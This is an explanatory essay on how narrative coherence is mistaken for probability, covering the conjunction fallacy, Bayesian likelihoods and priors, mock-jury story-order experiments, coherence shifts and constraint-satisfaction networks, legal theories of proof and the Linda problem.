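# Narrative coherence mistaken for truth in human and machine reasoning

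## What narrative coherence is, and how it differs from probability

Narrative coherence is the degree to which an account is free of contradiction, fits what usually happens and has all the parts a story needs. People often use it to judge how probable an account is, which often works but fails when an added detail makes the story better and less probable. For example, suppose the probability that a company's chief executive will resign this year is 0.10, and one in five such resignations follows the exposure of an accounting fraud. The probability that the chief executive will resign this year after such an exposure is then 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The version with the fraud is a better story because it includes a cause, but it is only one-fifth as probable as the resignation alone.

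The arithmetic is an instance of the conjunction rule: "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. In symbols, with the bar read as "given",

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A),$$

because P(B | A) is at most 1. Every resignation after a fraud is a resignation. The other 0.08 covers the chief executives who leave over ill health, a bad quarter or a better offer. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A. They point out that the rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, and that it survives in several rival theories of uncertain belief. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *The probabilistic turn*, draws a practical moral from it, the "razor of silence": drop one of two claims, without denying it, and what remains cannot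 be less probable than the pair was.

Extra detail misleads people when it supplies something the story lacked, such as a cause, a motive, or (in the Linda problem, the best-known experiment in the field) a trait that suits the character. Detail alone doesn't mislead them. A chapter of Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, reprinted in Thingfinder's *Plausible detail versus logical consistency* (2019), includes the question of whether it is more probable that Mark has hair or that Mark has blond hair. People have no trouble with it, because blond hair makes the description of Mark more specific without improving the story.

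Tversky and Kahneman tested a political example, similar to the resignation one, on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so mentioning a cause more than tripled the estimate. No forecaster saw both versions, so no individual broke the rule, but the two averages cannot both be right, because an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

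Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people find it more natural to ask how probable the effect is given the cause, and that the answer then raises their estimate of the probability that both happen. In the resignation example, if the exposure of a fraud has a probability of 0.025, then the probability of a resignation *given* an exposed fraud is 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.8. A reader who feels that a chief executive in that position would almost certainly have to go is right about this conditional probability, but the prediction was that both events would happen, which has a probability of only 0.02.

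### Fitting the evidence and being true

A forecaster looks ahead. A detective or a doctor more often looks back, from a clue to whatever produced it, and the tool for that is Bayes' theorem, after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes. Its odds form compares two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in the light of evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

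The last fraction holds the prior probabilities, which are how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. A prior often comes from a base rate, or how often something happens in the relevant class of cases. The middle fraction holds the likelihoods, which are how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. The first fraction holds the posterior probabilities, which are how probable each hypothesis is given the evidence.

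In everyday English "likelihood" means probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the technical usage unfortunate but by now unavoidable. Sober offers an example to help remember the difference. If gremlins were bowling in the attic, one would expect to hear a noise up there, so when one does hear a noise, the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood in the technical sense, even though it is still very improbable.

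The central confusion in this subject is mistaking a high likelihood for a high posterior probability. Likelihood measures how well a story fits the evidence, while posterior probability is how probable the story is given that evidence, and calculating it from the likelihood requires a prior. The mistake is easy to make because a hypothesis with a high likelihood does explain something. Sober regards likelihood as a plausible measure of explanatory power, but adds that a hypothesis may explain the evidence well even when there is ample reason to think it untrue.

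Suppose the chief executive cancels a speech the evening before giving it. One story is that investigators are about to bring charges. Another is that the chief executive has a cold. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Story | Prior | Probability of the cancellation if the story is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges are coming | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| A cold | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The cold is over four times as probable as the charges. The charges make a more vivid story and fit the evidence 4.5 times as well, but the cold was 20 times as probable before we considered the evidence.

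Dividing each product by the total probability of the cancellation, which includes every other reason for it, gives each story's posterior probability. If the two stories exclude each other, and the cancellation has a probability of 0.02 when neither is true, the total is about 0.065. The posterior probabilities are then 0.62 for the cold and 0.14 for the charges. The cancelled speech is strong evidence for the charges because it raises their probability almost fourteenfold, but the odds are still about six to one against them. A person who notices only the increase will think the vivid story has been confirmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the "base-rate fallacy" to this kind of confusion between how much a piece of evidence adds and how much evidence there is in total.

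A second clue of the same strength, independent of the first under either story, would multiply the odds by 4.5 again and make the charges and the cold almost equally probable. Sober gives a medical example with the same structure. A patient whose prior probability of tuberculosis is 0.001 takes a test that is positive for 96% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it. A positive result is therefore 48 times as likely with the disease as without it, but one such result still leaves the probability of disease under 5%. A second, independent positive result raises it to about 70%.

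Narrative coherence does not correspond neatly to either the likelihood or the prior. The requirement that a story fit what usually happens works to some extent like a prior (the gremlins fail it). But a story can meet that requirement at every step and still be improbable as a whole. If each of five steps has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, each is plausible, but the chance that all five happen is only about 0.33. The requirement that a story have all its parts matches probability even less well, because filling a gap with a guess adds a claim that could be false. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, an attorney who guesses at a motive or a method makes the case more coherent, but the guess can lower the case's probability and cannot raise it.

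An account can be coherent and still improbable, even when coherence is defined in terms of probability. Dahlman and Mackor (2019), in *Coherence and probability in legal evidence*, explore a definition on which the parts of an account cohere when they are positively relevant to one another, meaning that the truth of one raises the probability of another. Fraud and resignation meet this definition in the example above, where an exposed fraud raises the probability of a resignation from 0.10 to 0.8, but the probability of both is still only 0.02. Dahlman and Mackor agree that coherence can be translated into probability without losing anything. Dahlman concludes that the vocabulary of probability is superior because it is more precise, but Mackor does not think that follows.

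### Consistent numbers and accurate numbers

Statisticians use the word "coherent" in a different sense, for a set of probability judgments that obeys the rules of probability. A less confusing name for that property is probabilistic consistency. Tversky and Kahneman's article uses the word in both senses within a few pages, first for the attorney's case and then for estimates that would need adjusting to fit together. It also quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley's hope that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". Lindley meant probabilistic consistency, and Tversky and Kahneman did not share his hope.

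Narrative coherence and consistent probabilities can each occur without the other. Someone who gives the resignation a probability of 0.1 and the resignation after a fraud 0.3 has a coherent story but inconsistent probabilities, while assigning 0.5 each to heads and tails is consistent but involves no story.

Consistent judgments can also be inaccurate. The rules of probability restrict how judgments relate to one another but mostly leave their values open, so a person who gives the resignation 0.9 and the resignation after a fraud 0.6 has broken no rule, even if chief executives hardly ever resign. Checking the values requires data on outcomes. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 will happen. Calibration alone is fairly easy to achieve, though. If one chief executive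 in ten resigns each year, a forecaster who answers 0.10 for every company is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts don't show which companies are more likely to lose their chief executive.

The Brier score rewards both skills. It is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a resignation 0.8 and it happens, and gives a merger 0.3 and it does not happen. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A person who has a good story for every case, says 0.9 each time and is right 60% of the time scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 0.5.

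Researchers can apply the same measures to language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Many such models write intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought. A chain of thought about the cancelled speech could list the priors and the likelihoods and multiply them. It could also move from the cancellation to the investigators to the lawyers advising silence, with each sentence making the next seem more natural, and never mention the 0.01. Both would look like careful reasoning, and a reader could not distinguish them by length.

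### Where confidence comes from

In *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) describes confidence as a feeling that depends mainly on how well a person's story hangs together and how easily it comes to mind. In remarks that The Marginalian (2013) quotes, he describes a mechanism that makes the best story it can from the available information and takes little notice of what is missing. On this view, people can be confident on thin evidence, and having less evidence may even make them more confident because less of it can conflict with the story.

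The case that convinced Kahneman came from his national service in the Israeli army, where he helped assess candidates for officer training. Groups of eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a wall without the log touching it, while Kahneman and a colleague noted who led, who sulked and who gave up. The assessors usually formed a clear, consistent impression of each man and predicted his performance without much doubt. Every few months they compared their predictions with the judgments of commanders at the training school, and the predictions turned out to be only slightly better than blind guesses. They still felt as certain about the next batch of candidates, a confidence Kahneman called the illusion of validity.

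The story shows that people can stay confident in their judgments after seeing proof that their confidence is useless. It is weaker evidence that coherence caused the confidence. The assessors rarely had a muddled impression of anyone, so we can't check whether they were less confident in incoherent cases, and the account is one participant's recollection from decades later. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) reviews evidence that people fail to draw consistent probabilistic inferences from information that comes without a story. The assessors' failure rate was information of this kind, a number about the group, and they had to weigh it against a vivid hour of watching one man at a wall.

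One objection is that coherence is often the best available sign of truth. An account that contradicts itself has a probability of zero, so checking for consistency is a valid test. Fit with the evidence matters too, because Bayes' theorem combines a story's prior probability with its likelihood, which measures how well the story predicts the evidence. If the charges and the cold had begun with equal priors, the vivid story would have been 4.5 times as probable as the dull one, and choosing the better fit would have been correct. Outside textbooks, the priors are often unknown or disputed. The economist John Kay argues that probability theory works very well for games of chance, where the rules define every outcome, but that most problems in business and private life are not like that. In his view, people who prefer the more detailed story are judging which story is more believable.

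Dahlman and Mackor describe legal scholars who hold that courts should weigh evidence by its coherence, partly because a method close to how people already reason is more likely to be used. In philosophy, coherentists hold that mutual support among beliefs can justify them. Fake Nous' *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* defends this view against the charge that probability theory rules it out. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann treat coherence as raising confidence in a set of reports, other things being equal, when the reports come from independent and partially reliable sources. Those conditions matter, and Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, discusses formal results on when agreement adds nothing.

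Kahneman thinks an expert's quick judgment deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has been able to learn its regularities from prompt feedback. Anaesthetists have a better chance to learn this way than radiologists, and stock pickers have almost none. An experienced anaesthetist's sense that a clinical picture is coherent may therefore already reflect the base rates. Jurors have less opportunity to learn, because they seldom find out whether their verdict was right.

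## Jurors who judge by story: the mock-trial experiments

Researchers who study real trials seldom learn whether the verdict was right. One way around this is to keep the evidence the same, change how easily it forms a story, and see whether the verdicts change. The psychologists Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, did this with mock jurors, volunteers who hear a case and give a verdict with no legal effect. They were testing their own theory, the story model.

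Trial evidence is hard to follow. It can take days to present, and witnesses give it in fragments and out of order. Nobody may have seen the crucial events, and the rules of evidence often exclude testimony about motives. The meaning of each fragment also depends on the others, so a juror cannot give each one a fixed weight and add up the total. Pennington and Hastie propose that jurors rely instead on explanation-based judgment, in which they build a causal summary of the evidence and decide from that rather than from the separate items. In a criminal trial the summary is a story, and jurors reach a verdict in three stages.

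First the juror builds the story from the testimony, knowledge of similar events and expectations about what a story contains (initiating events, goals, actions, consequences and the states that go with them). Suppose two men quarrel in a bar, and one leaves and comes back with a knife. No witness can report what he meant to do with it, but the juror expects the story to include a goal, so the juror infers one. A juror who infers revenge and a juror who infers fear build different stories from the same testimony.

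Next the juror learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions, which define each verdict by its requirements for identity, mental state, circumstances and actions. These definitions are abstract, and jurors hear them once, at the end of the trial. Jurors' existing beliefs about a word such as "manslaughter" can also make its legal definition harder to learn.

Finally, the juror looks for the verdict that best matches the story. A juror considering self-defence, for example, may have to judge whether a man "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape". If the story does not meet every requirement of a guilty verdict beyond a reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

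According to Hastie and Pennington, in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, a juror who builds more than one story chooses between them based on coverage and narrative coherence. Coverage is how much of the evidence a story accounts for. Narrative coherence consists of consistency, plausibility and completeness. Consistency includes agreement with the evidence the juror believes. Under a further principle, uniqueness, a juror will be less sure of either story when both are coherent.

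Coverage and uniqueness bring the theory closer to Bayes' theorem than coherence alone would. Coverage resembles the likelihood, and uniqueness takes account of rival hypotheses, which Bayes' theorem also requires.

How plausible a story seems depends on what the juror already knows. In 1995 a jury acquitted the former football star O.J. Simpson of murdering his ex-wife and her friend, and black and white Americans reacted very differently to the verdict. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) suggests that many black Americans found it easier to believe the defence's claim that police had planted evidence, because they knew of more cases of police misconduct. If so, the two groups may have reasoned in the same way from different experience. This explanation came after the verdict, though, and Hastie and Pennington call their discussion of the trial speculative.

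### From interviews to an experiment

Pennington and Hastie first interviewed mock jurors who had just heard a case. The jurors summarized the evidence as stories, and those who chose different verdicts told different stories. They did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts or matched their stories to them, so the disagreement seemed to arise when they built their stories. But asking people about a verdict may prompt them to build a story they otherwise would not have.

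A memory test checked whether participants would build a story without being asked for one. After reaching a verdict, they said which sentences they recognized from the evidence. They more often "recognized" sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including some they had never heard, so they had evidently built a story unprompted. They could still have decided first and built the story afterwards to justify the decision.

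To find out whether stories influence verdicts, Pennington and Hastie made each side's story easier or harder to build. They played 130 college students a tape-recorded summary of a real murder trial, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, in 100 sentences. Fifty sentences made up the prosecution's case for first-degree murder, and 50 made up the defence's case for self-defence. Each side's sentences came either in the order of the original events (story order) or in the order in which the trial witnesses had given them (witness order). The prosecution always went first, and the students chose between murder and not guilty. The percentages who chose guilty were:

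| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The students heard the same 100 sentences in every condition, but they convicted two and a half times as often when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order as when only the defence's was. If the four groups were of similar size, each had about 32 students. Chance could then easily explain the gap between 59% and 63%, but not the gap of 47 percentage points between the other two groups.

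The students also rated a side's case as stronger when they heard it in story order, and their rating of one side depended on whether they had heard the other in story order. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the rest, whichever verdict they chose. This result fits the theory less well, since by the uniqueness principle two well-made stories should have left them less confident. Pennington and Hastie take it as a further sign that the strength of the rival story matters, but acknowledge that they had not predicted it.

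Lawyers can also use an opening statement to help their story. In an unpublished experiment that Hastie describes, 75% of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement had prepared them for the prosecution's story, and 40% when it had prepared them for the defence's. Hastie also writes that a weak defence story is worse than none, but the evidence for that is thin. Conviction rates were 48–54% with a weak story and 42–45% with no story, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

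### Whether order effects are errors

The same evidence cannot justify both a 78% and a 31% conviction rate, but it is less clear which students went wrong, or how. They may have overrated the side with the better story, or those who heard scrambled testimony may have missed real connections. A threat made in the afternoon means more to a juror who connects it with a knife bought that evening, and chronological order makes that connection easy to notice.

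On the second reading, story order helped the students use the evidence. The 59% conviction rate when both sides used story order would then be the best guide to what the evidence warranted, and the 31% rate would be lower partly because some students had not fully grasped the prosecution's case. The experiment cannot separate the two readings, because nobody knows the correct verdict. Either way, a lawyer's choice of order could decide a close case, which is a problem for a court even if no juror has committed a fallacy.

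Other research on order gives conflicting results. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado review some experiments in which the earliest evidence had the most influence and others in which the latest did. They also examine whether the timing of people's judgments matters. Pennington and Hastie, who developed the story model, studied the same question in 1992 by comparing a single judgment at the end with judgments after each item. According to Qiao and Lagnado, the 1992 work again found that story order affected decisions, this time compared with evidence arranged by legal issue. Even participants who judged item by item often departed from Bayes' theorem.

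Qiao and Lagnado ran their own comparison with 159 people. The case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. Participants read four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Among those who gave a judgment after every item, the final estimate of the probability of guilt averaged 0.67 when the prosecution's evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence's did. The order made no reliable difference for those who gave a judgment only after each block of four. In a second experiment, participants judged the first block item by item and the second as a whole, and the side whose evidence came last again had no reliable advantage.

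These results are consistent with the 1987 experiment, since Qiao and Lagnado varied which side came first, whereas Pennington and Hastie varied whether each side's sentences formed a chronological story. The results also fit the story model, because a person who builds one story from all the evidence has little reason to favour the side that spoke last.

Participants were less consistent, however, when they judged the evidence as a whole. Qiao and Lagnado also asked them how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior probability of guilt implied by each person's answers. Item-by-item judgments matched the implied probabilities fairly well. When a block of defence evidence came last and participants judged it as a whole, they put the probability of guilt at 0.50 on average, although their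 answers implied 0.63. This comparison tests probabilistic consistency, not accuracy, and some of the gap may arise because people find it hard to give a single likelihood for four items at once.

### Arguments that move with the verdict

Changing the order of the evidence shows that stories affect verdicts, but it doesn't show how a juror's opinion of each item changes along the way. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, measured those opinions before and after participants reached a verdict. They invented a lawsuit in which a software company, Quest, sues a shareholder, Jack Smith, for libel. Smith had posted a negative message about Quest's prospects on an online bulletin board. Quest's share price then collapsed and the company went bankrupt.

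The two sides disagree on six points. Was the message well founded? Did it cause the collapse? Did Smith act out of spite? Did he break a company regulation? Should the law regulate speech on the internet? And is the internet more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which is not?

Before learning about the case, students rated statements on each of these points, set in unrelated situations, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon based their main analysis on 48 students, leaving out six who changed sides during the study. The 48 split almost evenly, with 26 finding for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three-quarters rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

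The two groups' ratings had moved further apart by the time they gave their verdicts. On an average score where positive numbers favour Quest, students who would later find for Quest began at 0.37 and those who would find for Smith at −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Ratings on all six points had moved towards the verdict, and they had also become more closely correlated. Before the case, only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive, but afterwards 20 were. Students who had initially mildly agreed that the internet resembled both a newspaper and a telephone system now tended to accept one comparison and reject the other. Holyoak and Simon call this a coherence shift, meaning a change towards agreement with the conclusion a person is reaching.

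People who find Quest's arguments strong can be expected to decide for Quest, which explains why their ratings match their verdicts. It doesn't explain why their ratings of different arguments match each other, since whether Smith broke a regulation has no bearing on whether the internet is like a telephone system.

For a stronger test, Holyoak and Simon changed one fact and checked whether judgments on other points changed too. Half of a new group of 64 students read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism of companies, and the other half read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first version and 78% in the second. Taken together, the ratings on points other than Smith's motive shifted in the same direction.

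Some of that movement was reasonable. A man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have posted a falsehood this time, so it is sensible for a juror to doubt his message. The two points least connected to Smith's character are the regulation of speech and the comparison with a newspaper, and the difference between the versions was not statistically significant for either one alone.

Holyoak and Simon found more support in a statistical model that traced influence from Smith's history to his motive, then to the verdict, the newspaper comparison and finally a second lawsuit in which the same comparison mattered. The effect on the last rating was statistically significant but tiny. A shift of one standard deviation in Smith's history moved that rating by 0.04 of a standard deviation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that opinions spread through a case, but weaker evidence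 that they spread to questions they should not affect.

The students also misremembered their first ratings. When Holyoak and Simon asked them to recall those ratings about half an hour later, Smith's supporters remembered an average of −0.81 on points other than motive, but the true average was −0.34. People whose memories shift this way will find it hard to notice that they have changed their minds.

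### A network that settles on an answer

Holyoak and Simon explain coherence shifts with a constraint-satisfaction network. Each proposition in the case is a node with an activation, a number from −1 (firm rejection) to 1 (firm acceptance). Positive links join propositions that support each other, and negative links join propositions that conflict. The links run in both directions, so evidence strengthens a conclusion and is strengthened by it in turn. Holyoak and Simon used a close relative of ECHO, a computer program that the philosopher Paul Thagard built in 1989 to model how people choose between explanations.

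The network updates its nodes in rounds. The input to node *j* is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight *w* of the link:

$$net_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i(t)$$

The node's new activation is then

$$a_j(t+1) = (1-d)\,a_j(t) + \begin{cases} net_j\,(1 - a_j(t)) & \text{if } net_j > 0 \\ net_j\,(a_j(t) + 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *d* is a decay rate, often 0.05, which pulls an activation back towards zero when nothing sustains it. The factor in brackets is the distance left to 1 or −1, so each change gets smaller as the node approaches its limit.

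An invented example, a theft trial with four nodes, shows how this works. The nodes are "the DNA matches", "the defendant is guilty", "the eyewitness is right" and "the alibi is true". The DNA node stays at 1 throughout. Guilt has links of 0.2 to the DNA and to the eyewitness, and a link of −0.2 to the alibi. The DNA has no direct link to the eyewitness or the alibi, which both start with a mild acceptance of 0.1.

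In the first round, the input to guilt is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so guilt rises from 0 to 0.2. Because guilt was still at 0, the eyewitness and the alibi receive no input and decay to 0.095. In the second round, guilt sends 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the eyewitness and −0.04 to the alibi. The eyewitness moves to 0.95 × 0.095 + 0.04 × 0.905 = 0.126, and the alibi to 0.95 × 0.095 − 0.04 × 1.095 = 0.046.

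| Round | Guilty | Eyewitness is right | Alibi is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.126 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.473 | 0.181 | −0.029 |
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.250 | −0.119 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.324 | −0.215 |
| Settled | 0.911 | 0.785 | −0.785 |

The alibi and the eyewitness start out equal, but the alibi ends up firmly rejected, although no new evidence about either has come in. The change also raises the activation of guilt, which settles at 0.91 with two-way links. If the links ran only from the evidence to the verdict, the eyewitness and the alibi would cancel out and guilt would settle at 0.80. The extra 0.11 comes only from the DNA match, which now counts a second time through its effect on the eyewitness and the alibi. Activations are not probabilities, however, so the 0.11 does not measure an error.

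Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, give a formula for the quantity that such a network tends to increase as it settles:

$$\text{coherence} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_i\, a_j$$

The formula halves the double sum because the sum counts every pair twice. A pair adds to the total when its activations agree with the sign of its link. In the theft case the total rises from 0 to 0.20 after five rounds and to 0.47 when the network settles. The formula measures only how well the activations fit the links, so a network with false propositions or bad links can score just as highly.

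Holyoak and Simon's simulation of the Quest case began with almost neutral opinions, the strongest being a slight dislike of internet regulation. Within 50 rounds of adding the links from the lawsuit, the network accepted all of Smith's arguments, and the verdict for Smith reached 0.92. Among the 48 students, too, the initial rating on internet regulation was the only one that predicted the verdict. Holyoak and Simon offer the simulation as proof that such a mechanism can produce the shifts. Since they chose the links themselves, it doesn't show that the students' minds worked that way.

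### Shifts before any decision

A coherence shift might only be a justification that people supply after deciding. The psychologist Leon Festinger took this view of decisions in general. His theory of cognitive dissonance concerns the discomfort of holding inconsistent attitudes. According to *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002), he claimed that people weigh their options impartially until they have decided.

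Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, tested that claim by collecting ratings before anyone had given a verdict. In one experiment, students knew they would have to judge the Quest case but were told to wait for another judge's ruling. The average scores of students who later sided with Quest and those who later sided with Smith were 0.80 apart before they read the case, 2.23 apart while they waited, and 2.55 apart after the verdict. Most of the shift happened before the decision. Asking the students beforehand which way they were leaning made no difference.

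In another experiment, students tried to memorize the arguments for what they believed was a study of memory. The gap grew from 0.77 to 2.18 before anyone told them they would have to give a verdict. Simon and colleagues found similar shifts in students waiting for more information about the case and in students who expected to explain it to someone else. In a control group that made the first ratings twice without reading the case, the ratings did not shift.

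Readers of a dispute tend to take sides even when not asked to, so some of these students may have privately reached a verdict early. The experiments provide stronger evidence against formal commitment as the cause of the shift than against private opinion. But if trying to understand and remember a case is enough to produce the shift, jurors would find it difficult to follow a judge's instruction to keep an open mind until the end.

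### When a shift is a mistake

Simon and Read have extended the network account into a general theory called coherence-based reasoning. They argue that it can explain confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes), hindsight bias and many other biases that psychologists usually study separately. They think the process serves people well most of the time. For example, it lets a reader make out a word when every letter is smudged, because a guess about the word helps to identify the letters, and the letters help to identify the word.

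An old study that Simon and Read describe shows why a coherence shift is not in itself an error. Participants read about Bob, who thinks Jim is stupid and a bore. Bob admires some poems, then learns that Jim wrote them. Asked what Bob would do next, 46% said he would think better of Jim, and 29% said he would think worse of the poems. Both changes remove the conflict, but only the first is justified, because the poems are evidence about Jim's mind, while Jim's conversation is no reason to think less of poems Bob has already read and enjoyed.

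Simon and Read propose three standards, all outside the network, for deciding whether a shift counts as bias. People should base a conclusion only on relevant considerations, should not change their view of one item because of another that has no logical connection with it, and should reason from evidence to conclusion and not back again. Participants in some of their studies clearly violated the first standard. In a study of a student accused of cheating in an exam, participants were more inclined to think her innocent if they had read that a drunk driver had killed her brother.

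The rule against reasoning backwards is harder to defend in full. In a theft case that Simon and Read describe, adding DNA evidence against the suspect increased people's trust in an eyewitness. Some increase is justified, because if the DNA makes the suspect more likely to be the thief, it also makes a witness who picked out the suspect more likely to be right.

The error is to treat the witness's increased credibility as additional evidence. Suppose the identification is four times as probable if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, the DNA match is ten times as probable, and the two are independent under either hypothesis. Together they multiply the odds of guilt by 40. A juror who raises the witness's factor from four to eight because of the DNA match will multiply the odds by 80 instead, although no evidence justifies the doubling.

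The same distinction applies to a well-known experiment on the death penalty, which Simon and Read reproduced with ECHO. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each group thought the study that agreed with them was better, and each ended with more extreme views. A person with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it, so rating that study lower need not be irrational. The shift to more extreme views is harder to excuse, because the participants seem to have used their belief to grade the studies and then used the grades to strengthen the belief.

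ECHO produced the same pattern of ratings, but this only weakly supports the theory. Simon and Read already knew the result they wanted to reproduce, and they supplied the network with the links and a strong initial attitude. They also take the published findings on bias as given, so their theory cannot be used to settle whether a disputed finding is a bias.

Simon and Read regard the theory as compatible with Bayesian accounts of the mind. A Bayesian account describes the calculation that reasoning should approximate, while the network describes a mechanism that might carry it out. They cite work in which simple networks came close to the rational answer. If that holds for trials, a juror's sense that a story is coherent will often be a fair guide to the evidence. It will mislead when something irrelevant has a strong link to the verdict, or when the same evidence counts twice.

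### Comparing explanations as the legal standard

These criticisms assume that jurors should estimate probabilities. In *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019), the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that legal proof means comparing explanations. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation of the evidence should win. In a criminal case, the jury should convict if there is a plausible explanation in which the defendant is guilty and none in which the defendant is innocent. On this account, jurors who build and compare stories are doing what the law requires.

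In one argument against the probabilistic view, Allen and Pardo use the conjunction rule. Suppose a claimant has to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. Courts commonly tell a jury to find for the claimant if each element is more probable than not. If each has a probability of 0.6 and the two are independent, the claimant has met that test, even though the probability that both are true is only 0.36. Requiring a probability above 0.5 for the whole claim would remove the paradox, but claims with more elements would then be harder to prove. Allen and Pardo argue that the jury should instead compare the claimant's whole explanation with the defendant's, which may also be a conjunction.

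They also point out that evidence rarely comes with numbers. A juror who wants a base rate for the careless driver must choose among all drivers, drivers of that age and drivers on that road, with no legal rule for choosing.

The comparison they recommend is close to the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which also compares two hypotheses. But the better of two explanations can still be improbable. If the defendant says both that the driver was careful and that something else caused the injury, that account has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The claimant's explanation is more than twice as probable, at 0.36, but there is still a 0.64 chance that at least one element of the claim is false.

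Allen and Pardo allow a party to offer alternative explanations, so the defendant can reply that either the driver was careful or the injury had another cause. That reply covers the whole 0.64, but it will succeed only if the jurors add the alternatives together, and a claim that one or the other of these things did not happen makes a weak story.

Their account doesn't justify the verdicts in the order experiment either. The two sides' evidence supported the same explanations in all four conditions, so jurors who compared those explanations well would have convicted at about the same rate in each.

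## The Linda problem and the dispute over it

The mock-jury experiments had no correct verdict to compare the jurors' answers with. Tests of the conjunction rule avoid this problem, because anyone who ranks "A and B" as more probable than A is wrong whatever the facts, as long as they understood the question. Most of the dispute over the Linda problem is about whether people understood the question.

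Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she had cared about discrimination and social justice and gone on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Three of these were that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both. The other five were fillers, for example that she is a psychiatric social worker.

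Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Training hardly helped. Of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics, 85% did the same.

In an indirect version, one group's list had the combined statement and another group's list had the two separate ones. Tversky and Kahneman expected the error there because nobody could compare the combined statement with the separate ones. They expected people who saw all three statements to notice the overlap and apply the rule, but the average ranks were about the same in both versions.

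Another 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group. Of these, 85% put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller third, a reasonable ranking by resemblance. The average rankings by resemblance and by probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge probability by representativeness, or how well an outcome matches a model such as Linda's personality. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

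### Making the rule easier to see

Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the conjunction rule. Each version in this table showed each participant both options, "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller".

| Task | Participants | Committed the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
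| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |

The rating task and the "whether or not" wording both address the objection that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. They make that reading less likely, but most undergraduates still made the error.

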